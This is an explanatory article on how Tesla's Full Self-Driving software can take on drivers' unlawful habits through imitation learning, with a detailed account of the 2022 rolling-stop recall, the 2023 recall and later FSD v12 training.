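# Learned Imitation of Bad Human Driving Habits and Tesla's 2022 Rolling-Stop Recall

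## What does a car company learn from its customers' driving?

Some carmakers build their driving software partly from recordings of people driving. People break traffic laws, so software that learns from them, or that engineers tune to feel like them, can break the law in the same ways. The main example is a feature Tesla recalled in 2022, which let its cars roll slowly through all-way stops (intersections where every approach has a stop sign) without stopping. How a habit like that gets into a car depends on how the software works and what data Tesla collects from the cars it has sold.

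### FSD and its driver

The software is called Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Tesla labelled it "Beta" at the time of the recall and now sells it as FSD (Supervised). Despite the name Full Self-Driving, it is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat still has to watch the road at all times, as paultan.org's *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) noted when version 15 appeared in November 2026. That person remains responsible for the car while FSD is engaged and has to correct its mistakes by steering, pressing a pedal or switching it off. Any such correction is called an override.

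Many people now do this supervising. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with nobody at the wheel, but this section is about the cars that customers own and drive themselves.

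### Perception, planning and control

Engineers usually split driving software into three jobs. Perception works out what is around the car. Planning picks a path and a speed. Control turns that plan into steering, accelerator and brake commands. *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), a three-hour engineering presentation, shows how Tesla did each job in the year before the recall.

Tesla's software used a neural network for perception. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters, which engineers adjust until its outputs fit a set of examples. This one took images from eight cameras and produced what Tesla calls the vector space, a three-dimensional description of lane lines, curbs, signs, traffic lights and other vehicles, with their positions and velocities.

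The planner then had to find a path through that space for the next 10 to 15 seconds. It first ran a coarse search, simulating thousands of possible manoeuvres. In Tesla's example, the car needed to change lanes twice before a left turn. One candidate manoeuvre braked uncomfortably hard, and another sped past the neighbouring cars and risked missing the turn. The planner kept the manoeuvre that did best on safety, comfort and making the turn. It then smoothed the chosen path by reducing a combined penalty for closeness to obstacles, travel time and discomfort. Tesla ran the same planner for the other vehicles in the scene to estimate whether they would give way. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team and now heads Tesla's AI work, said the car would be "too timid" to be practical without this step.

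Engineers write most of this kind of planner by hand. They choose what it penalizes and how heavily, and they can add rules. If the car does something unlawful, they may be able to find the rule or number responsible.

A driving policy is the part of the software that turns what the car perceives into a path and a speed, whether people wrote it or a network learned it. Tesla has since moved to a learned policy. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) described a single network that takes in raw video and other sensor data and produces the car's next action. The network is end-to-end, meaning that Tesla trains it as a whole, with no hand-written driving rules between the camera images and the driving commands. Engineers can still have the network output its estimates of where lanes or traffic signs are, which helps with debugging, but only the commands move the car.

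His main argument for the change was that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, when a large puddle blocks part of a two-way street, a car should avoid the deep water but should also normally stay out of the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to decide how much weight to give each rule, then adjust both weights for how much of the road ahead is visible. Braking requires a similar compromise between a slow ride if the car brakes early and an uncomfortable one if it brakes late, and the right balance changes with speed.

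This argument is persuasive for puddles and comfort, where no statute specifies what the car should do. It is much less persuasive for stop signs, because the law requires a full stop and a programmer can write that rule into the software.

### What the fleet sends back

Fleet data means the video, control inputs and other records that Tesla collects from customers' cars. Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the fleet could produce roughly 500 years of driving data every day. Most of that is uneventful highway driving, and Tesla collects only the moments it has first identified as interesting.

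Tesla's cars save clips for the company when certain conditions, called triggers, are met. Some triggers are explicit rules, and others are small neural networks that each detect one type of scene. A third kind activates when the software's prediction doesn't match what happens. Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running by 2021, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021), which summarised a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. *Tesla AI Day 2021* described a typical clip as 45 seconds to a minute of video, along with GPS and motion readings. The clip may come from a Tesla engineering car or a customer's car.

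Tesla can also ask its fleet for more examples of a particular situation. While preparing to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, it found that its network lost track of the vehicle ahead when a truck shed snow over the cameras. Tesla had the fleet look for similar scenes and labelled 10,000 of the resulting clips within a week. It did the same for about 200 different conditions.

Labelling means attaching the right answers to a recording so that a network can learn to produce them. Tesla employed more than 1,000 people to do this in 2021, but they could not keep up, so large networks on its servers did much of the labelling. These networks can use later parts of a clip to label earlier parts. When a pedestrian disappears behind a van, for example, she is easy to follow because later frames show where she comes out.

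Tesla repeats this process in a loop. According to Dynamically Typed, it installs a new model in the cars in "ghost mode", where the model makes predictions without driving. Engineers study the predictions, refine the triggers, turn the model's mistakes into tests, add similar examples to the dataset and retrain the model. The first camera-only release went through seven rounds of this process.

The risk of learning drivers' bad habits depends largely on what the labels describe. The labels in these examples describe the scene, such as where a curb is or whether a car is parked. The driver's conduct barely affects them, since a stop sign gets the same label whether or not the driver stopped for it. The risk arises when Tesla uses the driver's own behaviour as the right answer.

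Tesla has been comparing its software with its drivers for years. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports that the company said its network keeps learning whether Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance system, is on or off. Computer scientist David Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022) explain that when a driver does something the software would not have done, the car records the moment as possible training data. In Tesla's example, a car was standing at the entrance to an intersection, and the software planned to slow down and yield. The human driver saw that the car was empty and drove past. A clip like this helps the network tell parked cars from waiting ones.

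The comparison finds disagreements between the driver and the software, but it does not show who was right. In the parked-car example, the human was right. But a driver who rolls past a stop sign where the software would have stopped creates the same kind of disagreement, and a person or a filter has to recognise that the clip is a bad example to learn from. Elluswamy said in his 2025 talk that Tesla selects its data for quality, but he did not say whether quality includes obeying traffic law.

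Asking drivers why they took over from FSD has been of limited help. After each takeover, version 14 showed a menu with the choices Parking, Navigation, Critical and Other, which stayed on the screen until the driver picked one. Many owners pressed "Critical" just to get rid of the menu, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla dropped the question in version 15.

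### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning is the training of a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy has to predict the human's action from the situation. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, a paper from the London company Wayve, give the objective in one line:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(\pi_{\theta}(o_i), a_i)$$

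Here *o* is what the sensors recorded at moment *i*, and *a* is what the driver did. The policy is *π*, with adjustable parameters *θ*, and *L* measures how far the policy's predicted action is from the driver's actual one. The goal is to find the policy that best predicts the driver's action in each recorded situation.

The Wayve team penalised squared differences from the human driver's speed and steering over a short stretch ahead. They also gave the network a route command (left, right or straight on), because you can't tell from a picture of a junction which way the driver meant to go. About 30 hours of city driving was enough to train a policy that could follow new routes, though the team judged its performance by a safety driver's interventions. The people who drove those 30 hours had no explicit instructions about how to drive.

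Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues took a similar approach at Siemens in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021). They asked someone to drive a Toyota Prius "naturally" along a 29-kilometre road and trained a planner to imitate the driving. The planner reproduced the driver's main pattern but lost the quicker fluctuations around it. The team expected this, since a penalty on average error pulls the planner towards average behaviour.

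The technical literature calls the recorded driver the "expert", but the formula contains no test of expertise and no term for traffic law. If the driver crossed a stop line at walking pace, the error is smallest when the policy does the same.

Tesla describes its training as more than imitation. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy said the network learns the action that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward". A reward is a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Tesla can do some of this in simulation, by letting the network drive through artificial video and checking whether it hits anything.

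The simulator is itself a network trained on recorded driving, and Elluswamy remarked that any kind of driving is good enough for this purpose. That seems right, because the simulator only has to predict what the cameras will see next, given some steering and pedal input. Recordings of a sloppy driver are therefore as useful as recordings of a careful one. The quality of the driving does matter for the policy, which learns the driver's choices.

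### How the stand-in and the goal come apart

A proxy failure happens when developers optimise a system for a measurable stand-in and it does worse on the real goal. Here the goal is safe and lawful driving, and the stand-in is what drivers do, or what they accept from the car without overriding it. Imitation works at all because the two usually agree. Recorded drivers mostly stay in their lane and brake for pedestrians. The stand-in and the goal conflict wherever a large share of drivers habitually breaks a rule.

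Elluswamy has been more hopeful about what human data can teach. In an October 2025 post that Teslarati quoted, he wrote that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". But a recording shows what somebody did, perhaps when late for work on an empty street. The pedal data cannot settle whether that person would want more than a million other cars to do the same. In his talk that month, Elluswamy warned that a model trained on a mass of driver data can be excellent at predicting recorded actions and still not drive well. He was talking about competence rather than law, but his warning means that Tesla does not take a close match with human drivers as proof of good driving.

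A car that rolls through stop signs looks the same to a pedestrian whatever the cause, but the repair depends on how the car acquired the habit. Engineers may write it into the code because they judge that customers or other motorists expect it. A network may learn it from recorded demonstrations without anyone having chosen it. Or customers may select it themselves, through overrides or a driving profile (a setting for how assertively the car drives). Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describes a version 15 feature that responds to overrides in this way. If a driver twice cancels the car's slowdown at the same speed camera, the car no longer slows down there.

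## What did Tesla's rolling-stop feature do, and why was it recalled?

Tesla's rolling-stop feature worked at up to 5.6 mph, roughly jogging pace. Tesla released it in October 2020 and recalled it fifteen months later, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that its vehicles have a safety defect and provides a free remedy. Tesla fixed this one with an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to visit a service center.

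### When the car would roll

A manufacturer that declares a defect has to describe it to NHTSA in writing. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which takes its name from the regulation that requires such reports, is the main record of how the feature worked. Tesla listed seven conditions, and the car would roll only if all of them held:

1. The driver had the function enabled in the FSD Beta profile settings.
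2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car then went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any condition failed, it stopped completely. Stopping was therefore the default, and rolling was an exception Tesla had added for quiet intersections. Tesla did not define "relevant" or "sufficient" in the report, or explain how close a pedestrian had to be to count as near.

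The recall covered 53,822 vehicles: Model S and Model X cars from model years 2016 to 2022, Model 3 from 2017 to 2022, and Model Y from 2020 to 2022. Tesla estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. Every car with the affected software had the function, whether or not its owner had switched it on, whereas a recall over a badly made part may include cars without the defect.

### From release to recall

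Tesla's defect report dates the feature to 20 October 2020, when the company sent firmware (the software installed in the car) release 2020.40.4.10 to a small group of early-access customers. Some press accounts put it a year later. Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, wrote that the cars had been able to roll since October 2021, but cited the defect report, which gives 2020. Another widely printed story, which ran in Claims Journal, gave the date as "Oct. 20" without a year, so readers in February 2022 would have assumed 2021.

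The rolling-stop feature was already a year old when FSD Beta 10.3 added "FSD Profiles", which let drivers control several behaviours, including rolling stops. The release notes, preserved in Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes*, are dated 24 October 2021, so Laing (2022), in *Two U.S. Senators raise concerns over a Tesla feature*, was right to date the "assertive" mode to the previous autumn.

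Tesla's first condition also can't have applied during the feature's first year, because there were no FSD Profiles in which to enable it. Tesla appears to have listed the conditions that applied at the time of the recall. It did not say whether the earliest testers had to switch the feature on.

Few cars had the software in that first year. According to CBS News' *Tesla Recall*, an Associated Press report, owners were testing FSD in about 2,000 vehicles in the third quarter of 2021 and in nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Most of the recalled cars had therefore received the feature within the previous four months.

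The public paid little attention until 9 January 2022, when The Verge's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ beta has an ‘assertive’ driving mode* (2022) publicized on-screen text stating that the car "may perform rolling stops". Street safety advocates had largely missed the profiles before then, according to Streetsblog's *Why Tesla can program its cars to break road safety laws* (2022). Twitter users began to alert NHTSA, and according to Claims Journal, the agency raised questions with Tesla because of the attention on social media.

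Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January to discuss the feature and its operating limits. It decided on a recall on 20 January and filed its report on 27 January. Firmware 2021.44.30.15, which Tesla planned to send out from early February, removed the feature. Its release notes, in Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta 10.10*, list rolling stops as disabled in every profile.

### How software that works as designed can be defective

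Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because the company had designed them to. The recall addressed that design choice, not the kind of malfunction most people associate with recalls, such as an airbag that doesn't inflate.

US law covers the rolling-stop feature because a vehicle's design can create an unreasonable risk even if the factory builds it perfectly. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents "because of the design, construction, or performance of a motor vehicle".

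NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin on automated driving that it treats software as motor vehicle equipment, including updates that a company sends out after the sale. To support a recall, the agency needs a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

NHTSA often shows that a part is defective by counting failures. If the part fails a significant number of times in normal use, the agency doesn't have to know why. The rolling-stop feature had no such failures to count. But NHTSA holds that a software hazard with a known cause is a defect even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The cause was known here because Tesla could list the exact conditions under which the car would roll.

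NHTSA ordinarily considers a risk unreasonable if it expects the defect to lead to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For a sufficiently serious hazard, even a very small number can be enough. The agency takes this approach from a 1977 appeals court ruling on General Motors carburetors that could cause engine fires. The court held that the law exists to prevent injuries before they happen. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, deaths or warranty claims connected with rolling stops, but under this test the feature could still pose an unreasonable risk.

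When NHTSA announced the recall, it said federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe".

States write the rules on stop signs, and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, told the Associated Press that it knew of no state where a rolling stop is legal. Its director, Jonathan Adkins, accused Tesla of "taking advantage of some of our worst behaviors on the road". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), gave an increased risk of a crash as the only possible consequence of failing to stop at a stop sign, and did not rely on state law.

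It would have been a weak defence for Tesla to say that the supervising driver should brake if a roll looks dangerous. According to the bulletin, NHTSA counts failures from foreseeable misuse, and it quotes a 1975 ruling that the law protects careless owners as well as careful ones. A driver who had chosen a profile with rolling stops also had little reason to intervene when the car performed one.

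Tesla would have had a better argument that the risk was small. The bulletin is guidance and does not bind a court. An engine fire is also a more serious hazard than a car rolling slowly through an intersection where it detects no one else. A judge might have found the expected harm too small to make the risk unreasonable, but Tesla chose to recall the cars rather than argue this in court.

### What "voluntary" means

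Tesla wrote in its report that it had "voluntarily" decided to issue the recall. The company went further on its website, writing in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that it had "proactively issued" the recall.

"Voluntary" is accurate in the narrow legal sense that NHTSA had not used its power to formally determine that the vehicles were defective and order a recall. "Proactively" is harder to defend, because NHTSA had already raised the matter, and Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* notes that the recall came the day after the second meeting.

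Tesla also could not have quietly ignored the problem, because a manufacturer must notify NHTSA of any safety-related defect and may face civil penalties if it doesn't. In practice, Tesla could either declare a defect itself or dispute that there was one and risk a formal investigation.

Once a company declares a defect, it has to fix the cars free of charge, write to their owners and send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports. It may not sell a new car with the defect until it has fixed that car. Tesla told owners in its letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists" in their vehicles.

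### Were there "no safety issues"?

Elon Musk disagreed, writing on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" with the feature. He said the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if it had a clear view and there were no cars or pedestrians.

This is hard to reconcile with what Tesla had just filed. The company had told NHTSA that entering an all-way stop without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision", and had given a maximum speed of 5.6 mph, nearly three times Musk's figure. Tesla published no data on how fast the cars usually rolled, though 2 mph may have been typical.

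Musk's argument has some merit, however. A car can't hit anyone if nobody is near the intersection, and the feature's conditions made the car stop whenever it detected someone. That removes most of the obvious danger. The remaining danger comes from what the software failed to detect or misjudged.

When the recall became public, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that towns commonly put up all-way stops to protect children where there is no crossing guard. He asked what happens when FSD decides that a child crossing the street is not "relevant". Stumpf noted that the software also had to recognise the all-way stop and the speed limits correctly. If it mistook a two-way stop for an all-way stop, drivers on the other road would have no stop sign and would not expect to give way.

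A full stop helps with these mistakes partly because it buys time to look. Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Take a car moving at speed *v* that brakes steadily at a rate *b*, stops at the line and stands there for *T* seconds. Braking takes *v/b* seconds, and a car that kept rolling would cover the same distance in half that time. The extra observation time before the car enters the intersection is therefore:

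$$\Delta t = \frac{v}{2b} + T$$

The feature's top speed was 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second. A car rolling at that speed covers the last five metres before the line in 2 seconds. A car that approaches at the same speed, brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and pauses for one second takes about 3.6 seconds, which gives it about 1.6 seconds more to look.

In those extra 1.6 seconds, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than two metres, which may be enough to come out from behind a parked van. A car travelling at 30 mph on the cross street covers about 22 metres.

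Stopping also gives the driver a better chance of braking in time if the software misses a pedestrian. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and react, then brakes hard at 4 metres per second squared, a car rolling at 2.5 metres per second travels about 4.5 metres before it stops, far enough to cross a typical crosswalk. At Musk's 2 mph, it travels about 1.4 metres. His version of the feature would have been considerably safer than the one Tesla described to NHTSA.

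Extra time helps the software when the problem is temporary, such as when a van hides a pedestrian or the cameras briefly have a poor view. If the network cannot recognise a particular kind of road user at all, the car may still drive on with twice as long to detect them. But the driver and the person in the road also have longer to notice the danger.

The lack of known crashes is only limited evidence that the feature was safe. If cars make *n* rolling stops without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Tesla did not report *n* or how many owners had the feature switched on, and most of them had had the software for only a few months.

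Any single rolling stop was probably not very dangerous, given the low speed and the conditions. But for there to be "no safety issues", the software would have to detect every relevant road user and read every intersection correctly, and Tesla itself told drivers at the time that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". NHTSA's claim that not stopping can increase the risk of a crash is more modest and better supported.

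### Did the remedy hold?

Tesla removed the feature, and nothing in its later recall filings suggests that it came back. But a year later, NHTSA was again concerned about Teslas not stopping fully at stop signs.

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about how FSD Beta behaved in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Tesla again called the recall voluntary, but its own chronology begins with NHTSA's request, which makes it even clearer than in the earlier recall that the agency initiated it. The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, every car with FSD Beta installed or pending installation.

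Three of the four situations involved yellow lights, changes in the speed limit, and turn-only lanes from which the car might drive straight on. The fourth involved stop signs, where NHTSA and Tesla described the problem differently. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), describes cars entering an intersection "without coming to a complete stop". Tesla referred to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when no other road users were around.

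Tesla's wording implies that the car stopped, though perhaps so briefly that it didn't seem to, while NHTSA's implies that it sometimes didn't stop at all. Neither document gives measured speeds, so the disagreement can't be settled from them. NHTSA's account deserves more weight because the agency had tested the software. Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, quoted NHTSA's finding of an unreasonable risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". That complaint was broader than the one in 2022, when NHTSA objected to one function at one type of intersection.

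Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths from any of the four behaviours, though it had found 18 warranty claims that might be related. Musk objected to the word "recall" for an over-the-air update, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" But the legal definition depends on whether a car has a safety defect, regardless of how the repair is delivered. In its second letter to owners, also titled *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla again declared that a defect existed, although it disagreed with NHTSA.

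Tesla's 2023 remedy was less definite than its 2022 one, which had switched off a function. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the company changed how the car slows down before a stop sign so that the manoeuvre would "feel more perceptible and natural". In the notes, Tesla does not mention a minimum time at a standstill or promise that the wheels will stop turning. "Natural" is an odd standard for this fix because a rolling stop feels natural to many drivers.

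Tesla's first remedy therefore disabled only the rule that allowed rolling stops at quiet intersections. The rest of the software still controlled how the car slowed down and how long it waited, and apparently it did not always bring the car to a full stop. How much of that behaviour came from Tesla's engineers and how much from recorded driving depends on how Tesla had built the planner.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the second update could achieve. Raj Rajkumar, who also teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon, told Krisher he doubted a software update could fix everything NHTSA had listed, since cameras "can miss a lot of things". That limitation is a good reason to doubt the car's judgement that an intersection is empty, but the car doesn't need better cameras to stop at a sign it has already detected.

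The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, put more emphasis on the driver. It argued in *Tesla recall highlights more widespread issue with partial automation* that fully attentive drivers could prevent every problem in the recall, and that Tesla did too little to keep them attentive. But attention may not be enough at a stop sign. Tesla's description focused on intersections with nobody else around, where even an attentive driver may see no reason to brake.

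## Was the rolling stop learned from drivers or written by engineers?

Tesla's engineers almost certainly wrote the rolling stop that the company recalled in 2022. People often say instead that a neural network learned it by watching customers roll through stop signs. The confusion is understandable because a later version of FSD did learn from customers' driving and did roll over a stop line. *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12*, a 2023 forum post, called this learned "California creep" the same behaviour that had led to the earlier recall. The two versions behaved alike at the stop sign, but Tesla had built them differently.

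### Evidence in the defect report

Tesla has not published the code, so the best evidence is its own description of the feature. Tesla told NHTSA that the rolling stop was a "functionality" "designed to allow" the car through without a complete stop, and listed the seven conditions that had to be met first.

At least one of those conditions, the speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the intersection, looks nothing like a habit learned from drivers. Hardly anyone checks the cross street's speed limit before rolling through a stop. Drivers may well roll more often on slow streets, but a network that had learned from them would probably have rolled less often on faster roads, with no sharp change at 30 mph.

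The car stopped completely whenever a condition for the rolling stop wasn't met, which is stronger evidence that engineers wrote the behavior. Tesla later said that only about 0.5 percent of drivers stop completely. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a network that simply copied drivers would rarely have stopped completely anywhere.

Drivers could also turn the feature on or off in their profile settings. This proves little on its own, because engineers can train a learned policy to drive differently depending on a setting. But Tesla's remedy was to disable the feature, and it reported no other difference between the old and new firmware to NHTSA. If the habit had been spread across a network's parameters, Tesla would have had no single function to switch off.

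The 5.6 mph speed limit also suggests that engineers wrote the rule. It is an odd number to choose in miles per hour, but it equals 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres per hour. Engineers usually work in metric units, so somebody probably typed 2.5 into the code and Tesla converted it for the American regulator. The match could be a coincidence. Multiples of half a metre per second are about 1.1 mph apart, so roughly one in eleven speeds given to the nearest tenth of a mile per hour would match one by chance.

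This evidence shows that engineers wrote the rule for when the car could roll, but not how the car set its speed between 0.1 and 5.6 mph when it did. Engineers could have put hand-written conditions around a manoeuvre that a network had learned. Whether they did depends on how the planner worked at the time.

### Tesla's planner before version 12

When Elluswamy presented the planner in *Tesla AI Day 2021*, ten months after the rolling stop first reached customers, it chose between paths using penalties that engineers had defined. Elluswamy compared the result with human driving, showing a graph of the car's sideways acceleration during a manoeuvre and saying that a recording of a human driver would look much the same. The planner had produced that curve by reducing discomfort, without copying a recording.

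He presented learning as the next step. His example was a parking lot where the car had to get past curbs, cones and parked cars to reach a space. A standard search algorithm, guided only by the straight-line distance to the space, examined 400,000 points before it found a path. Adding a navigation route cut this to 22,000. When a neural network guided the search, the planner needed only 288.

Tesla wanted to use the same method on city streets. The networks would learn partly from explicit penalties, such as those for collisions, and partly from "human intervention and other imitation data". Even then, a conventional planner would have produced the final steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy was describing a system his team was still building, so it's unlikely that imitation produced a feature Tesla had released the previous October.

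At Tesla's next AI Day, in September 2022, its engineers said that the planner now used small neural networks to help score possible paths. One network, trained on FSD Beta drivers' interventions, estimated how likely a path was to make the driver take over. Another, trained on human driving, estimated how closely a path resembled what a person would do. The planner used these scores along with its checks for collisions and comfort.

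That presentation came eight months after the recall. If Tesla had an early version of the human-likeness score in its cars by 2020, the score could have influenced how fast the cars rolled, but the hand-written conditions would still have determined whether they could roll.

The score may be more relevant to the incomplete stops that NHTSA complained about in 2023. A planner that favours human-looking paths could stop only very briefly at an empty intersection, or not at all. Tesla has never said whether this contributed. Ordinary code could also have caused the problem, for example by treating any speed close to zero as a stop.

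Walter Isaacson (2023) gives a similar order of events in *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of his biography of Musk. He writes that for years Autopilot followed rules, such as stopping at red lights, which engineers wrote and updated by hand in hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code. In December 2022, almost a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk about a "neural network path planner" that would learn from human driving. At that stage, Tesla planned to use it alongside the rules. When drivers kept intervening in the same situation, the team adjusted both the rules and the network.

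Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X*, published the following summer, says the move from programmed logic to neural networks began in 2020, the year Tesla released the rolling stop. It gives no source for the date and doesn't say which decisions moved first, so it is weak evidence against Tesla's much more detailed account from 2021.

### Why 2.5 metres per second?

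Tesla has not explained why its engineers allowed rolling stops or how they chose the limits. They may have picked a speed from which the car could stop almost immediately. A car travelling at 2.5 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 0.8 metres. Early testers may also have complained that full stops felt slow or annoyed the drivers behind them.

Alternatively, the engineers may have used fleet data to set the limit at the speed customers usually rolled. Customers' habits would then have shaped the feature, but because an engineer gave deliberate approval, not because a network learned the habit without anyone noticing. Tesla knew what the software did, since it told drivers on screen that the car might perform rolling stops.

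### The switch to a learned planner

By mid-April 2023, according to Isaacson, Shroff's team had a test car with only a "bare minimum" of rules-based code. Musk rode in it through Palo Alto for 25 minutes without touching the steering wheel. The software had learned from video recorded by customers' cars, and the team had found that it worked poorly until it was trained on at least a million clips.

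Isaacson asks whether a system trained on ordinary drivers would be only as good as the average driver. Shroff answered that Tesla used only clips in which people had "handled a situation well". Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

This standard would exclude a lot of bad driving, such as tailgating or harsh braking, but it might not exclude rolling stops. Passengers tend to reward a smooth ride, and few would take away a star because the driver rolled gently through a stop sign at an empty intersection. Isaacson doesn't mention any instruction to reject clips with incomplete stops.

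Tesla also saw some rule-breaking as a strength of the new planner. Shroff showed Musk a road littered with trash cans and fallen traffic cones, where the car got through by crossing lane lines and "breaking some rules as necessary". That is sensible when debris blocks the lane, but a network trained on human driving has to learn from its examples which rules can be broken and when. Most drivers' behaviour suggests that the rule about stopping completely can be broken almost always.

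### The August 2023 demonstration

Musk demonstrated the new software in late August 2023, when he streamed a 45-minute drive through Palo Alto on X, formerly Twitter. The car was a Model S running an unreleased build of FSD version 12. Together, several press accounts of the drive make it fairly clear who said what.

Musk made the claim about deleted code. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) quotes him as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Tesla Oracle reports nearly the same words and makes clear that he meant the control stack, the part of the software that decides how the car drives. Shroff had given Musk the same number in April, when he said the new planner could eventually let Tesla delete 300,000 lines. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X*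 quotes Musk as saying "There is no line of code that says stop at a stop sign" and reports that he also said no code tells the car to wait a certain number of seconds.

The figure of 0.5 percent came from Musk's passenger. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first said barely 5 percent of drivers come to a complete stop, and the passenger corrected him. Kothari identifies the passenger as Elluswamy and says he was citing data that Tesla had analysed. Kothari gives the figure as the share of people who actually stop at stop signs, but Notebookcheck gives it as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs, a much stricter standard.

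According to Kothari, Musk said that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. He didn't explain how. Tesla could have added more clips of drivers who stopped completely, given those clips more weight in training, or penalised the network for rolling through stop signs in simulation.

The training had not fully removed the habit. At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the stop line and continued without stopping. One mistake by unfinished software doesn't establish how often it rolled through stops, and Electrek complained that the poor picture quality made the car's performance hard to judge at all.

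Musk's claim that no code told the car to stop is compatible with his claim that Tesla had trained it to stop, because Tesla had moved the instruction from the planner's code into the choice of training examples. He acknowledged during the drive that someone has to curate those examples, and Tesla Oracle reports that the curation software itself used both conventional code and AI. People at Tesla still decided how the car should behave at a stop sign, but they could no longer write that decision as a rule for the car to follow and had to rely on the network to learn it from examples.

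In 2020, engineers had to add an exception to make the car roll through stop signs. But in version 12, a network that imitated typical drivers would roll by default, so engineers had to intervene in its training to make it stop fully.

### Complaints about long stops

Tesla sent version 12.1 to its first outside testers on 28 December 2023, and some soon complained that the car now waited too long at stop signs. One was Tony Tong, who works in artificial intelligence and drove more than 500 miles with the software. autoevolution's *Tesla FSD Beta Tester Shares His Honest Opinion About V12.1* reports that he found it more natural than version 11 and liked how smoothly it slowed for speed bumps, but that its most notable fault was the time it spent at stop signs.

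Owners on the Tesla Motors Club forum had the same complaint about version 12.1.2. One suggested that Tesla had made the problem worse with "overweighted training to get complete stops".

Drivers who stop completely are often waiting for something, such as a pedestrian or a car on the cross street. If Tesla searched its fleet data for complete stops and gave them extra weight, it may also have collected many long waits. A network trained on those clips could plausibly learn to wait even when the intersection was empty.

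But a few enthusiasts' impressions are only anecdotal. None of these owners reported timing the stops, and a driver who normally rolls through stop signs may think any lawful stop takes too long. The complaints also have other possible explanations. The owner who suggested overweighting pointed out that many of the slow stops happened on hills in San Francisco, where the main camera may point at the sky and the car has to find cross traffic at the edge of another camera's view. Someone else in the thread noted that even people get confused at four-way stops, because it's hard to tell who stopped first when nobody stops completely.

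The published accounts also don't say when Tesla added the special stop-sign training. During his drive in April 2023, Musk tapped the accelerator because the car was "too deferential at a four-way stop sign", according to Isaacson. His complaint fits the theory of overcorrection only if the training came before that drive, since otherwise the hesitation began before its supposed cause.

Tesla could settle the question by training the network with and without the extra emphasis on complete stops, then comparing how long each version waits at the same intersections. It has not published such a comparison.

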